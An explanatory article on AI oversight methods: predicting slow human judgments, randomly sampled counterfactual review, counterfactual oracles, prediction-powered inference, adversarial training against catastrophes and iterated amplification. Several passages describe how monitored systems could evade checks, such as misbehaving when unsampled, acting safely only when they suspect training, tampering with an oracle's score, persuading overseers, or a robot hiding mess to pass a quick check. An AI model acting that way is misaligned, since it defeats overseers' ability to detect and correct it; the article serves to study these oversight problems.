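# Training a fast model to predict slow human judgment from rare samples

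## What does it mean to amortize a costly judgment?

Developers use human judgments to train AI systems and to check their behavior. Some of these judgments take seconds, such as whether a reply is rude. Others take hours, because the person has to trace sources, run code or consult a colleague. A busy system makes too many decisions for people to spend hours on each one. Since about 2014, researchers have therefore studied how to collect careful judgments for a small share of the decisions and train a fast model to predict them for the rest.

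Suppose a company runs a research assistant that makes a million decisions about which sources to trust and what to leave out of a summary, and carefully reviewing one decision takes five hours. Reviewing them all would take five million hours, or about 2,500 people working for a year. *Predicting Slow Judgments*, a project page by the research nonprofit Ought, also gives five hours as the time a single judgment of this kind could take.

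The assistant here is the *policy*, meaning the AI system whose decisions somebody has to evaluate. The *overseer* is the person or group, possibly with AI help, whose evaluation counts as the standard. The *predictor* is the fast learned model that estimates this evaluation for decisions the overseer never sees. The *sampling rate*, written e, is the share of decisions that go to the overseer. If the predictor runs on every decision, then

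cost per decision = e × (cost of one slow evaluation) + (cost of one prediction)

In *Human in counterfactual loop*, an essay on the online encyclopedia Arbital, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano gives the example of randomly selecting 0.001% of decisions for human review. At that rate, the overseer reviews ten of the million decisions. At five hours each, the ten reviews take 50 hours, or 180,000 seconds. That averages 0.18 seconds of human time per decision, compared with 18,000 seconds if the overseer reviewed every decision.

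Under this formula, the overseer can also take the time to be thorough. If each review took ten hours instead of five, the average human time per decision would rise from 0.18 to 0.36 seconds, which hardly anyone would notice. Reducing e further saves little once prediction accounts for most of the time per decision.

The formula leaves out training, which is a large omission because ten labels are very few for learning a difficult judgment. Christiano argues that a capable predictor needs little direct data because it can draw on related information. For example, someone who has heard a person ask for care with some boxes can guess what that person would think of a plan to drop them. Christiano adds that many similar systems can share one set of labels. Both points are plausible, but a very low sampling rate then depends on a predictor that already knows a good deal about people.

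### Where the word comes from

In accounting, to amortize a cost is to spread it over the period in which the purchase is useful. Statisticians and cognitive scientists borrowed the word for *amortized inference*. Inference here means working out the probability of something unknown from what one has observed, and the exact calculation often takes a lot of computation. Gershman and Goodman (2014), in *Amortized Inference in Probabilistic Reasoning*, pointed out that most inference algorithms are "memoryless", meaning they repeat the full calculation for every question, even one they have already answered. Gershman and Goodman proposed that people store earlier inferences and reuse them.

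To test this, they told 146 people that an enemy was bribing a hierarchy of military officers, and asked which officers would defect. One of the harder questions contained an easier one as a step. People's answers to the easier question helped predict their answers to the harder one if they were asked the easier one first (a correlation of 0.28), but not if they were asked it afterwards. A second experiment found that people also answered faster when they could reuse earlier work.

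Amortizing can mean storing answers and combining them, but in later work the word usually refers to learning a mapping, a model that takes a question and quickly produces an approximate answer in one step. *Amortized Bayesian Inference for Models of Cognition* (Radev, Voss and colleagues) uses neural networks this way where standard methods become intractable. *A theory of learning to infer* (Dasgupta, Schulz and colleagues, 2020) proposed that people also learn such a mapping, and that it adapts to the questions they usually meet. By changing the mix of questions, the researchers could control whether people gave too little weight to new data or to their prior beliefs.

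In the AI oversight schemes, the overseer's review is the slow calculation and the predictor is the learned mapping. The psychology research suggests checking the predictor when the mix of questions changes, since a mapping adapted to one mix can make systematic errors on another. It is not evidence that the approach works for hard evaluations.

### Quick judgment, deliberated judgment and truth

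A developer has to choose which of three things the predictor should predict. The *quick judgment* is what the overseer would say within seconds or a few minutes. The *deliberated judgment* is what the same overseer would say after long thought, research, discussion or AI assistance. The third option is the truth, for questions that have a true answer.

*Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the difference between quick and careful judgments with a student who wants video lectures for a thesis. Clicks and likes mostly record quick judgments, but the student would prefer the verdict of someone who had checked the lecture against its sources. The two judgments agree when the lecture is inaudible or off topic, but differ when it sounds fine and is full of errors.

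The same person's judgment can also change a lot with more time. Evans's slides for a 2017 workshop, *Predicting Slow Judgment*, give the example of an imagined judge, Alice, who assesses a claim by the politician Mitt Romney that he had cut the size of the Massachusetts government. She gives it a 50% chance of being true after 20 seconds, 40% after a minute, 20% after about five minutes, 25% after nine, and 0% after long research.

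Quick judgments take little effort and are good enough for many purposes, but they can mislead when a developer trains a policy to score well on them. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al., 2016) gives the example of a robot that cleans an office. Ideally, the robot would be judged by how happy its users would be after "a few hours looking at the result in detail". Training has to rely on a quicker check, such as whether the user looks pleased on entering the room, and a robot can pass that check by hiding the mess under the rug.

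Developers should aim for the truth directly when a program can check the answer, and they need no overseer in those cases. Elsewhere, Evans identifies two obstacles. Many evaluations depend on preferences, so there is no fact for the predictor to match. Even for factual questions, the labels a developer can collect are the judgments of experts, some of whom are wrong. A predictor trained on these labels learns to predict what experts would say, even if its designers call the target the truth.

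### Predictor error and overseer error

Put the evaluations on a scale from 0 to 1. For a given decision, let P be the predictor's estimate, D the deliberated judgment and T the true value. The distance between two points is never greater than the length of a detour through a third, so

|P − T| ≤ |P − D| + |D − T|

The first term on the right is the predictor's error and the second is the overseer's error. The distance from the truth is at most their sum. By the same rule, |P − T| is at least |D − T| − |P − D|. As the predictor's error shrinks towards zero, both bounds approach the overseer's error, and further improvement in prediction cannot bring the distance below it.

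Suppose a summary deserves a score of 0.2 because its main source is a forgery. The overseer misses the forgery in a five-hour review and gives the summary 0.7, which is 0.5 too high. The predictor estimates 0.6, which is 0.1 from the overseer's score and 0.4 from the correct one. A perfect predictor would have estimated 0.7, so predicting the overseer more accurately would have made this evaluation slightly worse.

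Random errors in the overseer's reviews are a milder problem than consistent ones. A predictor that learns the overseer's average rating over many similar cases will smooth out occasional lapses, such as those made when tired, and may be more accurate than a single review. It will still reproduce any blind spot that affects all the reviews.

Christiano describes the same division in his Arbital essay. He writes that, with a strong predictor, any failure of the system comes either from the predictor or from a mistake that would also have happened under human oversight. This division helps identify the cause of a failure, but it does not guarantee safety. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper et al., 2023) lists among the fundamental problems that people can give poor feedback on hard examples even with perfect information and extended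 time.

More labels and a better model reduce the predictor's error, but reducing the overseer's error requires improving the evaluation itself, with more time, better evidence or AI assistants. Iterated amplification improves the evaluation in rounds, training each fast model on the judgments of a slower, assisted evaluator. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) describes the ideal as the feedback a person would give if they fully understood the AI system's reasons and had unlimited ability to reflect. For questions of preference, where T has no obvious meaning, that ideal can serve as T. A five-hour review of such a question then has an error too, which is whatever further reflection would have changed.

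### The approval-directed agent

In 2014, Christiano made an early proposal for an agent built around predicted judgments, which survives as Arbital's *Approval directed agents*. The agent, Arthur, estimates how highly a human overseer, Hugh, would rate each possible action if Hugh considered it at length. Arthur then takes the action with the highest expected rating. In one version, he predicts the rating from 0 to 1 that Hugh would give if Hugh understood the situation and had a few hours to decide.

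Christiano contrasts this with an agent that pursues a goal. A goal-directed chess program picks moves that win, including moves nobody understands, whereas Arthur picks moves that Hugh would think are good. Arthur can therefore do no better than the weaker of the two, because an action has to look good to both. Christiano accepts this limitation because he expects mistakes to do less damage. If Hugh were apathetic and rated actions carelessly, Arthur would act carelessly too, whereas an agent with a slightly wrong goal might work against its users and hide it. Christiano argues for this but has no experiment to support it.

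The proposal needs a predictor because Arthur must have the ratings before he acts, and Hugh takes hours to produce one. Arthur must also have a rating for every option, including those he will reject. With 20 options at each of a million decisions, Hugh would have to spend 100 million hours rating them. Nearly all the ratings therefore have to remain hypothetical, which is also what makes the idea appealing. A hypothetical Hugh can oversee many agents at once, think longer than any practical schedule allows, call on assistants and powerful computers, and evaluate very small steps, such as which line of play a chess program should examine next.

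Prediction also changes how Hugh should rate actions. Christiano imagines Arthur deciding whether to drive over a bridge. Arthur thinks it has a 1% chance of collapsing and expects Hugh to know whether it will. If Hugh gives 1 to the best action and 0 to every other, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and staying put has 0.01, so Arthur crosses. Suppose Hugh instead gives 0.995 for needless caution and still gives 0 for driving onto a bridge that collapses. Crossing still has an expected rating of 0.99, but staying put now has about 0.995, so Arthur stays. Arthur predicts correctly in both cases, but the first rating scale ignores how much worse a collapse is than needless caution.

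Longer deliberation is not necessarily a better target, even ignoring the extra time and effort it takes. Someone who thought for a very long time might end up with different priorities, and might even conclude that the world is a simulation. Christiano prefers "a few hours" because it is close to ordinary life and easier to predict.

He was least comfortable with an Arthur who learns approval purely from labelled examples, and would not have used one where the stakes were high. He thought an agent that could answer questions in natural language was the easy case. That case has since become practical. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* notes that developers can now prompt a language model to give an evaluation, as well as train a *reward model*, which scores outputs so that another model can learn from the scores. But human oversight "is, and will continue to be, expensive",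 according to the same document, which treats the supervision budget as fixed.

Recent experiments come close to Christiano's design. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) trained agents to maximise only the immediate reward of each action, which could include an overseer's estimate of how useful the action would be later. They note that this estimate could come from a slow process, such as a prediction market or a whole research project, or from a learned model. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) tried a learned model in one of their test environments, a small grid game in which an agent can cheat by blocking a camera and then scoring twice. With exact approval, the agent behaved as intended 99.9% of the time and never cheated. In Heath's best run with learned approval, it also never cheated, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. The comparison is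 uneven, because the 99.9% comes from the original experiment, which used about a million training steps, and Heath's run used 1,536. Heath attributes the shortfall to too little optimisation, and we can't tell from this pilot how much of it a better predictor would recover.

Such a test should ideally measure the *retained fraction*, the share of the slow evaluator's advantage over a quick baseline that the fast model keeps. If quick judgments are right 60% of the time, deliberated ones 80% and the predictor 75%, the retained fraction is three quarters. It depends in part on how the developer divides the budget between the number of evaluations and their depth, meaning the time, evidence and assistance behind each one. Fifty hours allows ten reviews of five hours or a hundred of half an hour. With the ten long reviews, the predictor learns from better judgments but has very few examples.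 The hundred short reviews give it more examples, but of a judgment that may be wrong.

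## How can checking a few random decisions guide all the others?

An overseer who reviews only ten decisions in a million can still shape the rest if the system predicts a review for every decision and has no information about which predictions somebody will check. Christiano developed this idea in the Arbital essay that the 0.001% figure comes from. He compares it with three familiar kinds of supervision. A fully autonomous system runs without people, a human in the loop tells the system what to do, and a human on the loop watches and can override it. Christiano adds a *human in the counterfactual loop*, where the system does what it predicts a person would have told it to do if asked.

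### One decision, step by step

Suppose the research assistant must decide whether to rely on a source. The predictor estimates the rating the overseer would give each option after a five-hour review, and the assistant takes the option with the highest estimate. A computer then randomly selects the decision for review with a probability of 1 in 100,000. If it is selected, the overseer reviews a record of the decision with the relevant context, and the developer trains the predictor on the result. The assistant acts on the predicted review whether or not the decision is selected.

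The coin flip comes before the prediction in Christiano's essay and after the learner's decision in his Arbital follow-up, *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*. Either order works if the predictor can't see the result, and flipping afterwards makes that easier to ensure.

Reviews are used only to train and check the predictor, so the assistant never waits for them and they can arrive long after the decision. The overseer can therefore take weeks or be a large group, and Christiano even mentions a democracy. But if the assistant makes a million decisions a month and reviews take a month, a new kind of mistake can affect about a million decisions before the first correction arrives.

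Christiano gives two reasons for not letting the rate of reviews fall to zero. First, an overseer who steps in once a century may have forgotten what the job is. He considers this a weak constraint because it applies to each person, not each machine, so one person could oversee a warehouse of thousands of machines by carefully reviewing a few decisions a day. Second, reviews provide training data. A system that knows little about people may need regular reviews to predict the overseer well, and even a sophisticated one needs some contact with the overseer to learn how its own decisions will be judged. Real reviews also give the predictor a concrete event to predict. Without them, the developer would have to ask what a person would say if trained as an overseer, and nobody could check the answer.

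### Why the system must not foresee the coin

Developers usually collect labelled examples, train a system on them and then deploy it. The system can fail if the world changes after training, or if the examples contain a coincidence that doesn't hold elsewhere. Developers can address both problems by labelling a random subset of the live decisions and continuing to train on those labels. Christiano writes that if the learner can't predict which decisions will be selected, "there can't be any noticeable difference between the training and test data".

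The reason is a short piece of probability. Let X stand for everything about a decision, including the predictor's estimate. If the chance of heads is e whatever X is, then by Bayes' rule

Pr(X | heads) = Pr(heads | X) × Pr(X) / Pr(heads) = e × Pr(X) / e = Pr(X)

Because decisions are chosen for review at random, the reviewed and unreviewed ones come from the same distribution. The predictor's record on the reviewed decisions is therefore fair evidence of its accuracy on the rest.

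If the overseer reviewed only weekday decisions, the predictor could become accurate on weekdays and stay poor at weekends, and no review would reveal it. A system could also deliberately misbehave on Saturdays. Christiano doubts that researchers will ever need a cryptographically secure random number generator to prevent this, and he expects less demanding precautions to be enough in most cases. He values the scheme mainly because it shows that a very robust solution exists and requires fairly few resources.

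The guarantee also assumes that sampling and training continue for as long as the system runs, or the predictor will fall behind as the decisions change. The overseer must also judge a sampled decision as they would have judged any other. Even then, the guarantee is only that the reviewed decisions are drawn fairly, not that the predictor is good, because a few fairly drawn decisions may all be easy cases.

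A comment on Arbital illustrates how a good predictor can still fail. A person can look inside ten barrels and the AI can't. The first nine contain red balls, and each time the person says "red". The AI predicts "red" for the tenth, which contains white balls. The prediction is reasonable given the AI's evidence, but obviously wrong to the person. Random reviews will teach the predictor about white balls if white balls keep turning up, but if they turn up only once, at a decision that matters, the overseer probably won't review that decision.

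### Answers that change the outcome

Researchers also arrived at the same procedure while studying AI systems that only answer questions, which they call *oracles*. An oracle can still affect the world through its answers. If everyone believes a forecast that a company will do well, investors and customers may make it come true. Training for accuracy can therefore favour self-fulfilling forecasts.

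Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, proposed a *counterfactual oracle* to remove this incentive. In a small random share of cases, which they call erasures, nobody reads the answer. An automated system waits for the real outcome and scores the answer for accuracy. In all other cases people read the answer, but the oracle scores zero regardless of what it answered. The oracle can therefore get a good score only by forecasting what would happen if nobody read the forecast.

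They tried this with a small neural network that forecast the profits of 26 invented companies. Each company had a fixed profit between 0 and 25 if the forecast stayed hidden. If people saw the forecast, the profit was 70% of that fixed profit plus 60% of the forecast. A company that would have earned 6 earned 7.8 after a public forecast of 6. The network's error fell to zero in the hidden cases and stayed above zero in the public ones, as intended. Training on the public cases could have led it to forecast 10.5 for the same company, because publishing that forecast would make it true (0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5).

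Dai (2019), in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, pointed out that this is the same procedure as Christiano's. An erasure means that somebody has selected the case for training. Dai also stated a condition that people usually take for granted: whoever produces the label may see the question but must not be influenced by the oracle's answer.

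In the counterfactual loop, the overseer should therefore finish the review before seeing the model's prediction of it. Otherwise, a prediction could score well by persuading the overseer. Actions are harder to isolate than answers, because Christiano's system acts on its prediction even when the coin lands heads. In *Online guarantees and AI control*, on Arbital, he notes that the action may have changed the world, and perhaps the user's judgment, by the time a score arrives. A late review is safer if the overseer works from a record saved at the time of the decision.

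Dai thought calling the design safe went too far. A system that keeps learning can adjust to new conditions, but it may behave very badly while it adjusts. Training might also produce a model that pursues something other than accuracy on the current question. In the comments, Alex Turner objected that a physical machine computes the score, so a capable enough oracle might tamper with it. Another reader imagined several groups running oracles with separate coins. When one group hides an answer, the others may still publish theirs, so each oracle learns from a world that the others have influenced. The reader suggested the groups would have to share one coin.

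### Correcting the average

The reviews can also correct the predictor's average directly, without any further training. Let P be the predictor's estimate for a decision and D the deliberated judgment, as before. Let S be 1 if the coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. The corrected estimate is

V = P + (S/e) × (D − P)

On tails, V is the prediction. On heads, it is the prediction plus the predictor's error multiplied by 1/e, because each reviewed decision must represent 1/e decisions.

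Suppose P = 0.6, D = 0.7 and e = 1%. Then V is 0.6 in 99 cases out of 100, and 0.6 + 100 × 0.1 = 10.6 in the other. The average is 0.99 × 0.6 + 0.01 × 10.6 = 0.7, which is the deliberated judgment. This works for any numbers because S is e on average, so S/e is 1 on average, and the expected value of V is P + (D − P) = D. Statisticians call such an estimate *unbiased*. It stays unbiased however bad the predictor is, provided that P doesn't depend on how the coin lands.

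A bad predictor makes the estimate noisier. S has variance e(1 − e), and V multiplies it by (D − P)/e, so

Var(V) = e(1 − e) × (D − P)²/e² = ((1 − e)/e) × (D − P)²

With e = 1%, the first factor is 99. A prediction error of 0.1 then gives a variance of 0.99 and a standard deviation of about 1, which is far too large to be useful for a single decision on a scale from 0 to 1. For the average of 10,000 decisions with independent coins, the standard deviation is 100 times smaller, about 0.01. Without a predictor (P is always 0), the standard deviation of that average would be about 0.07 if every review gave 0.7.

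That comparison overstates the predictor's benefit. Much of the 0.07 comes from chance variation in how many decisions the overseer reviews, and dividing by the actual number of reviews removes it. A fairer baseline is the ordinary average of about 100 reviews, which has a standard error of 0.03 if the reviews vary with a standard deviation of 0.3. The predictor still cuts this error to about a third, which would otherwise take nine times as many reviews.

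The corrected estimate converges on the average of the overseer's deliberated judgments, so if the overseer misses forgeries even after deliberating, the correction won't fix those errors.

### Prediction-powered inference

Survey statisticians used this correction long before anyone applied it to AI. *Fixed-Size Active Statistical Inference* (2026) traces it to work on survey sampling from 1976 and on missing data from 1994. Its current popularity in machine learning comes from Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*. Their method takes the average prediction over a large unlabelled set and subtracts the average prediction error measured on a small labelled set. The 95% confidence interval is

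(average prediction) − (average error) ± 1.96 × √(σ²_error/n + σ²_prediction/N)

Here n is the number of labelled cases, N is the number of unlabelled ones, and each σ² is a variance. With 100 reviews, prediction errors with a standard deviation of 0.1, and 10,000 predictions with a standard deviation of 0.3, the interval is about ±0.02, compared with ±0.06 from the reviews alone. The method requires no assumptions about how the predictor works or how accurate it is. In its basic form, it does require that both sets come from the same distribution and that the predictor was fitted on other data.

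In *Active Statistical Inference*, Zrnic and Candès (2024) wrote the estimate in the coin-flip form used above and showed that a uniform sampling rate gives the prediction-powered average. They were mainly interested in sampling rates that rise where the model is unsure.

The counterfactual loop can keep retraining its predictor on the reviews without setting aside separate data. *Pro-Active Inference* (2026) shows that the estimate stays unbiased at every sample size if each review's correction uses the predictor as it stood before that review came in.

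Developers often use a language model to grade the outputs of other models, but these automated judges have biases. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) corrects for these biases with a small set of human labels, and tests the method on a public benchmark and in a live comparison of two product versions. In *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, Kim (2026) has the judge score every case and people score a subsample, then calculates how many human ratings a study needs to detect a difference reliably.

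A weak judge may not be worth using at all. Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, derived the fixed sampling rate that gives the most precise average for a given budget:

best e = √( (cost of a prediction / cost of a review) × M / (σ²_D − M) )

M is the average squared error of the predictions, and σ²_D is the variance of the reviews. If the predictions have a root-mean-square error of 0.1, the reviews have a standard deviation of 0.3, and a prediction costs a thousandth as much as a review, it is best to review about 1.1% of decisions. For the best rate to be 0.001%, a prediction would have to cost less than a billionth as much as a review. As M approaches σ²_D, predictions stop helping, and it is better to review every case in a smaller sample. The formula is for measuring an average when decisions are plentiful, so it doesn't give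 the number of reviews needed to train a predictor.

Real judges can fail to meet that threshold. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) compared the language model GPT-5.2 with human preferences on 39,716 pairs of chatbot replies. They agreed on 68.34%. If the verdicts are coded as 0 and 1, the average squared error is about 0.32, while the variance of a yes-or-no label can't exceed 0.25. These verdicts would therefore add more noise than they remove if used at full weight.

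The usual remedy is to give the predictions less weight. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) describes doing this by multiplying every prediction by a constant. The estimate is unbiased for any fixed constant, and with a well-chosen one it is always at least as precise as an estimate from human labels alone. For a judge that agrees with people 68% of the time, the best constant would save only about 13% of the human labels if both verdicts are equally common. In the GPT-5.2 study, researchers instead trained a classifier to find the comparisons where the model and people were likely to agree.

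### When one bad decision is enough

A reliable average can hide a few terrible decisions. Suppose the overseer would score 50 of 10,000 decisions 0, but the predictor gives each of them 0.9. Together they lower the true average by 0.0045, which is less than half of the standard error of 0.01 worked out above, so nobody looking at the corrected average would notice them.

The overseer might notice by reviewing one of the 50 bad decisions. At e = 1%, each bad decision goes unreviewed with probability 0.99, so all 50 go unreviewed with probability 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.61. A 95% chance of catching at least one requires 299 bad decisions, since 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 0.05. In general, the number required is roughly 3/e, or about 300,000 at Christiano's rate of 0.001%. To have a 95% chance of catching at least one of the 50, the overseer would have to review 5.8% of all decisions. That means about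 580 reviews instead of 100, or 2,900 hours instead of 500.

Random review does much better against failures that repeat. At e = 1%, the probability that a thousand bad decisions all escape review is about 0.00004. If each one does little harm and is reversible, the overseer will usually find the problem early and retrain the predictor. But a single irreversible act has a 99% chance of escaping review, and even if it is reviewed, the review comes too late because the system has already acted.

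Mathematical guarantees about a predictor's total performance have a similar gap. In his essay on online guarantees, Christiano considers a predictor that does at least as well overall as any strategy a person could follow. If it beats people at 1,000 trivial predictions, such as details that look random to them, it could get up to 1,000 important predictions completely wrong and still match the best person overall. He considers this behaviour very unnatural. The problem would disappear if the predictor also had to do as well as a person who could consult it, since that person would use ordinary judgment when the stakes were high. Christiano found this fix unsatisfying, and it still compares total performance.

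In AXRP's 2022 podcast interview *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, the researcher credits Christiano with splitting the alignment problem into judging whether an action was good, which people find hard, and preventing rare catastrophes. The counterfactual loop mostly helps with the first, because it makes long, careful reviews practical.

### Training on constructed disasters

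Christiano's own proposal for the second part is *Learning with catastrophes*, from 2016. He defines a catastrophe as something too harmful to accept even once, such as a self-driving car speeding up in a residential area and hitting a pedestrian. Training can start before the system makes its first real decision, because a developer can construct a situation, run the system in it and ask the overseer whether the resulting record shows a catastrophic decision.

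With unlimited computing power, this would be enough. Before each real episode, the developer would search every possible situation for one where the system acts catastrophically, add it to the training data with a penalty, and repeat until none remained. Christiano argues that a competent learner would need only a limited number of these corrections. The obstacle is the search, because the number of possible situations grows exponentially with the number of facts that describe them. Twenty yes-or-no facts allow about a million combinations, and a hundred allow about 10³⁰.

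Christiano therefore suggests replacing the full search with a form of *adversarial training*, in which a second AI system learns to invent situations where the first one fails. The first system would go on to a real episode only after the second had found no failure in a set number of attempts. Christiano saw serious problems with this method and didn't think it could work on its own. The method also needs a judge who can recognise a catastrophic decision, and a powerful system might make one that looks harmless to a person. He proposes that people and AI assistants judge together, as a team more competent than the system in training.

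The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* describes how failures can survive such training. Users may happen to enter inputs that nobody tried, or attackers with more resources than the developer had may search for them. As failures become rarer, finding them also takes more computation than a developer has. *Online learning 2 bandit learning with catastrophes* adds that developers may not know which inputs the system will meet in use, and that mistakes during training are harmless only while the system stays inside its simulation.

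Developers can also try to estimate the danger from milder evidence. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) measures how likely each query in a test set is to cause harmful behaviour, then extrapolates from the riskiest queries to the much larger number a deployed model will receive. This could warn developers about failures that a sample of reviews would miss. The forecast depends on future queries resembling past ones and on the test set including queries risky enough to extrapolate from, and developers can't be certain of either for a kind of disaster that has never happened.

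Another option is for the overseer to approve each of the most dangerous decisions in advance instead of sampling them at random, but the system then has to recognise which decisions are dangerous.

Constructed cases also lose the main advantage of random sampling, which is that the system can't tell which live decisions will be checked, because the overseer picks them after it has acted. A constructed disaster may look artificial, and the Alignment Research Center warns that an intelligent system could avoid acting catastrophically whenever it suspects that it is in training. It would then pass the constructed tests, and the developer would learn little about what it does in real situations.

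## How does iterated amplification train a fast model on a slower, assisted one?

Random reviews keep a predictor's judgments close to the overseer's, even when the overseer is wrong. *Iterated amplification* tries to improve the overseer's judgment by using copies of the fast model as assistants. Each copy takes a piece of the problem, such as checking a source's dates or looking up its author, and the overseer combines their findings. The developer then trains the model to reach the same conclusion on its own, and the improved model assists in the next round.

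*Amplification* makes the evaluator stronger, and *distillation* trains the fast model to reproduce the stronger evaluator's answers. In the first round the assistants add little, so distillation is much like predicting an ordinary slow judgment, as Ought points out. In later rounds the model helps produce the judgments it then learns to predict.

### One round of the loop

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes the method for a system that answers questions. A human expert receives a question and thinks of a subquestion that would help. A copy of the model answers the subquestion. The expert repeats this a fixed number of times and then answers the original question. The researchers train the model to predict the expert's answer from the original question alone.

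X starts out answering at random, so H gets no useful help and can only answer questions that need none. X learns to copy those simple answers. H can then answer slightly harder questions by splitting them into simple ones, X learns those answers too, and the process repeats with harder questions. Suppose every question splits into three, ten levels down. A team working through the whole tree would have to produce about 59,000 answers at the lowest level (3¹⁰). H needs only three answers from X, because X has already learned to answer questions one level down in a single step.

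Christiano and colleagues illustrate the purpose with a choice between two designs for a public transit system. A model could imitate people's judgments of the designs, but those may be poor. It could learn from how transit systems turn out, but each result takes ten years. With assistants, H could ask which design costs more, which serves riders better and what might go wrong with each. The assistants' training would have covered smaller questions, such as maintenance costs. H must still decide how much risk to accept in return for a cheaper system. The hope is that X learns these value judgments from the way H combines the answers.

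OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) compares the method with the one behind AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself. AlphaGo Zero searched ahead to improve on the move its network first proposed, then trained the network to predict the result of the search. The rules of Go determine who wins, but no such rule exists for the transit question, so the only standard for a good answer is the way H splits questions and combines the results.

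The method therefore works only if H and several copies of X do better together than one copy does alone. Christiano and colleagues argue that even a 10% gain from ten copies is enough, since it gives X something to learn. They also point out that human organisations often outperform individuals, despite office politics and conflicting interests that copies of X wouldn't have.

### A second model that imitates the human

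X needs far more training questions than a person could work through, even with help. Christiano and colleagues therefore trained another model, H′, to imitate what H does when choosing subquestions and turning the replies into an answer. Four processes run at the same time:

1. H answers randomly drawn questions with help from X, and the computer records each of H's choices.
2. H′ learns to predict those choices.
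3. H′ takes H's place and answers many more questions with help from X.
4. X learns to give the answers that H′ and X produced together, but without help.

This saves human effort in two ways. After training, X answers alone, so nobody has to split up questions for it. During training, H′ produces X's examples, so H only has to provide enough examples to train H′. H can provide fairly few because H′ learns single steps rather than how to solve whole problems.

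Using H′ applies the sampling scheme from the previous section to steps of reasoning. As in that scheme, H has to keep supplying fresh examples until training ends, because H′ must predict how H will react to X's replies, and those replies change as X improves.

H can also help with material too long for one person to read. To find the main risks in a hundred-page design document, H might ask X about parts of it and look at a few passages directly. X reads the whole document, while H and H′ see only the questions, the replies and the passages they look up.

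### The 2018 experiment

In the experiment, a hand-coded algorithm replaced the human. Christiano and colleagues gave X five kinds of mathematical puzzle. In one, X had to find where an item ends up after the same shuffle of 64 items is repeated up to 63 times. The others involved finding the distance between two points in a network, finding the label on a connected group of points, evaluating a variable defined in terms of earlier variables, and adding up a function's values over all inputs that match a pattern.

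To find where an item ends up after 13 repeats of the shuffle, the algorithm queries X for the item's position after six repeats, then for where an item in that position goes after six more. It then looks up the last move. Two or three repeats need only lookups, so X could learn those first and use them to learn longer sequences.

The algorithm made between 6,000 and 24,000 decisions per task. A model trained in the ordinary way, on correct answers, needed tens of millions of examples, roughly a thousand times as many. The two counts aren't quite comparable, because an example contains a correct final answer, while a decision contains only a way of splitting a question or combining replies. At worst, X learned modestly more slowly than the model trained on correct answers.

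The method used about twice as much computation per question. Producing each training answer took three to ten calls to both X and H′. The researchers trained X on each answer about ten times, so producing the answers took about as long as training on them. They ran the two jobs in parallel to finish in the same time. If expert attention is a developer's scarcest resource, saving that much of it would be well worth doubling the computation.

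A real expert would probably have to supply many more examples, because a person's way of splitting messy questions is harder to imitate than a short program. Christiano and colleagues write that their experiments don't test whether people can split up interesting real tasks. They also chose puzzles whose subquestions were already among X's training questions. For realistic tasks, the developer would have to anticipate what H might ask and train X on it.

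### How small errors grow

X was always less accurate than the assisted system it imitated. Losing some accuracy once may be tolerable, but in iterated amplification the next round builds on the less accurate model. A later section covers how large the loss tends to be.

Suppose an answer is right only if three subanswers are all right. Suppose also that errors are independent, that H makes no mistakes, and that each distillation costs one percentage point of accuracy. If X has accuracy a on questions at one level of difficulty, its accuracy at the next level is

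a³ − 0.01

X's accuracy is 0.99 on the simplest questions, which H can answer alone. It falls to 0.96, 0.88 and 0.66 on the next three levels, and would be 0.28 on a fifth. As long as errors are rare, the error rate at each level is roughly three times the rate at the level below, plus one percentage point.

The developer can train X to near-perfect accuracy on each level before moving up. If distillation lowered accuracy by only a hundredth of a point, X would still have an accuracy of 0.996 on the fourth level. But that takes a lot of data. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) reports that, in tests on small question-splitting tasks, halving a model's prediction loss on new examples required multiplying the data by a constant that depended on the task. If that constant were four, cutting the loss to a hundredth would take 10,000 times as much data. Computers can generate the extra examples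 for X, but H has to supply those for H′, whose mistakes also carry over to the next level.

Christiano and colleagues moved on to larger puzzles once X predicted 85% of its training answers correctly. They kept mixing in smaller puzzles, which presumably let X continue improving at the easy questions while it learned the hard ones.

Another remedy is to have three copies of X answer each subquestion and let H take the majority answer, which reduces a 1% error rate to about 0.03%. In the example above, X's accuracy would then stay at about 0.989 on every later level, but H would need nine replies per question instead of three. These figures assume that the copies err independently, which is doubtful for copies of one model. Voting also lowers accuracy on questions that each copy usually gets wrong. If each copy is right 40% of the time, the majority is right only 35% of the time.

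Open-ended answers are harder to put to a vote because no two may be alike. In Christiano's proposal for this case, *reliability amplification*, three copies discuss a decision, each proposes an action, and each then votes for every proposal it approves of. Two good copies can outvote a bad one if they recognise a good proposal more often than chance. The discussion takes time that the copies could have spent on the problem, and the scheme fails if the bad copy is much cleverer than the others. Christiano thought that cascading failures could be fatal to the whole approach if nothing like this worked.

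H can also check the replies. In the network puzzle, the algorithm gets two suggestions for the next point on a route and tests whether each is connected to the starting point. If both are, it compares distances and keeps the closer one. If the replies are inconsistent, it can return a question mark instead of a guess. Checking takes extra questions. It works well here because a single lookup shows whether two points are connected, whereas establishing whether a source is trustworthy takes longer.

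### Tests with people

Ought spent several years testing whether people can do what the algorithm did in 2018. Ought (2018) studied *factored cognition*, in which people split a hard problem into small pieces that others can work on without knowing the whole problem. In a toy case, Ought's software needed only two worked examples to take over all further evaluation of expressions in the lambda calculus, a minimal programming language. Those expressions follow exact rules, so the same steps apply every time.

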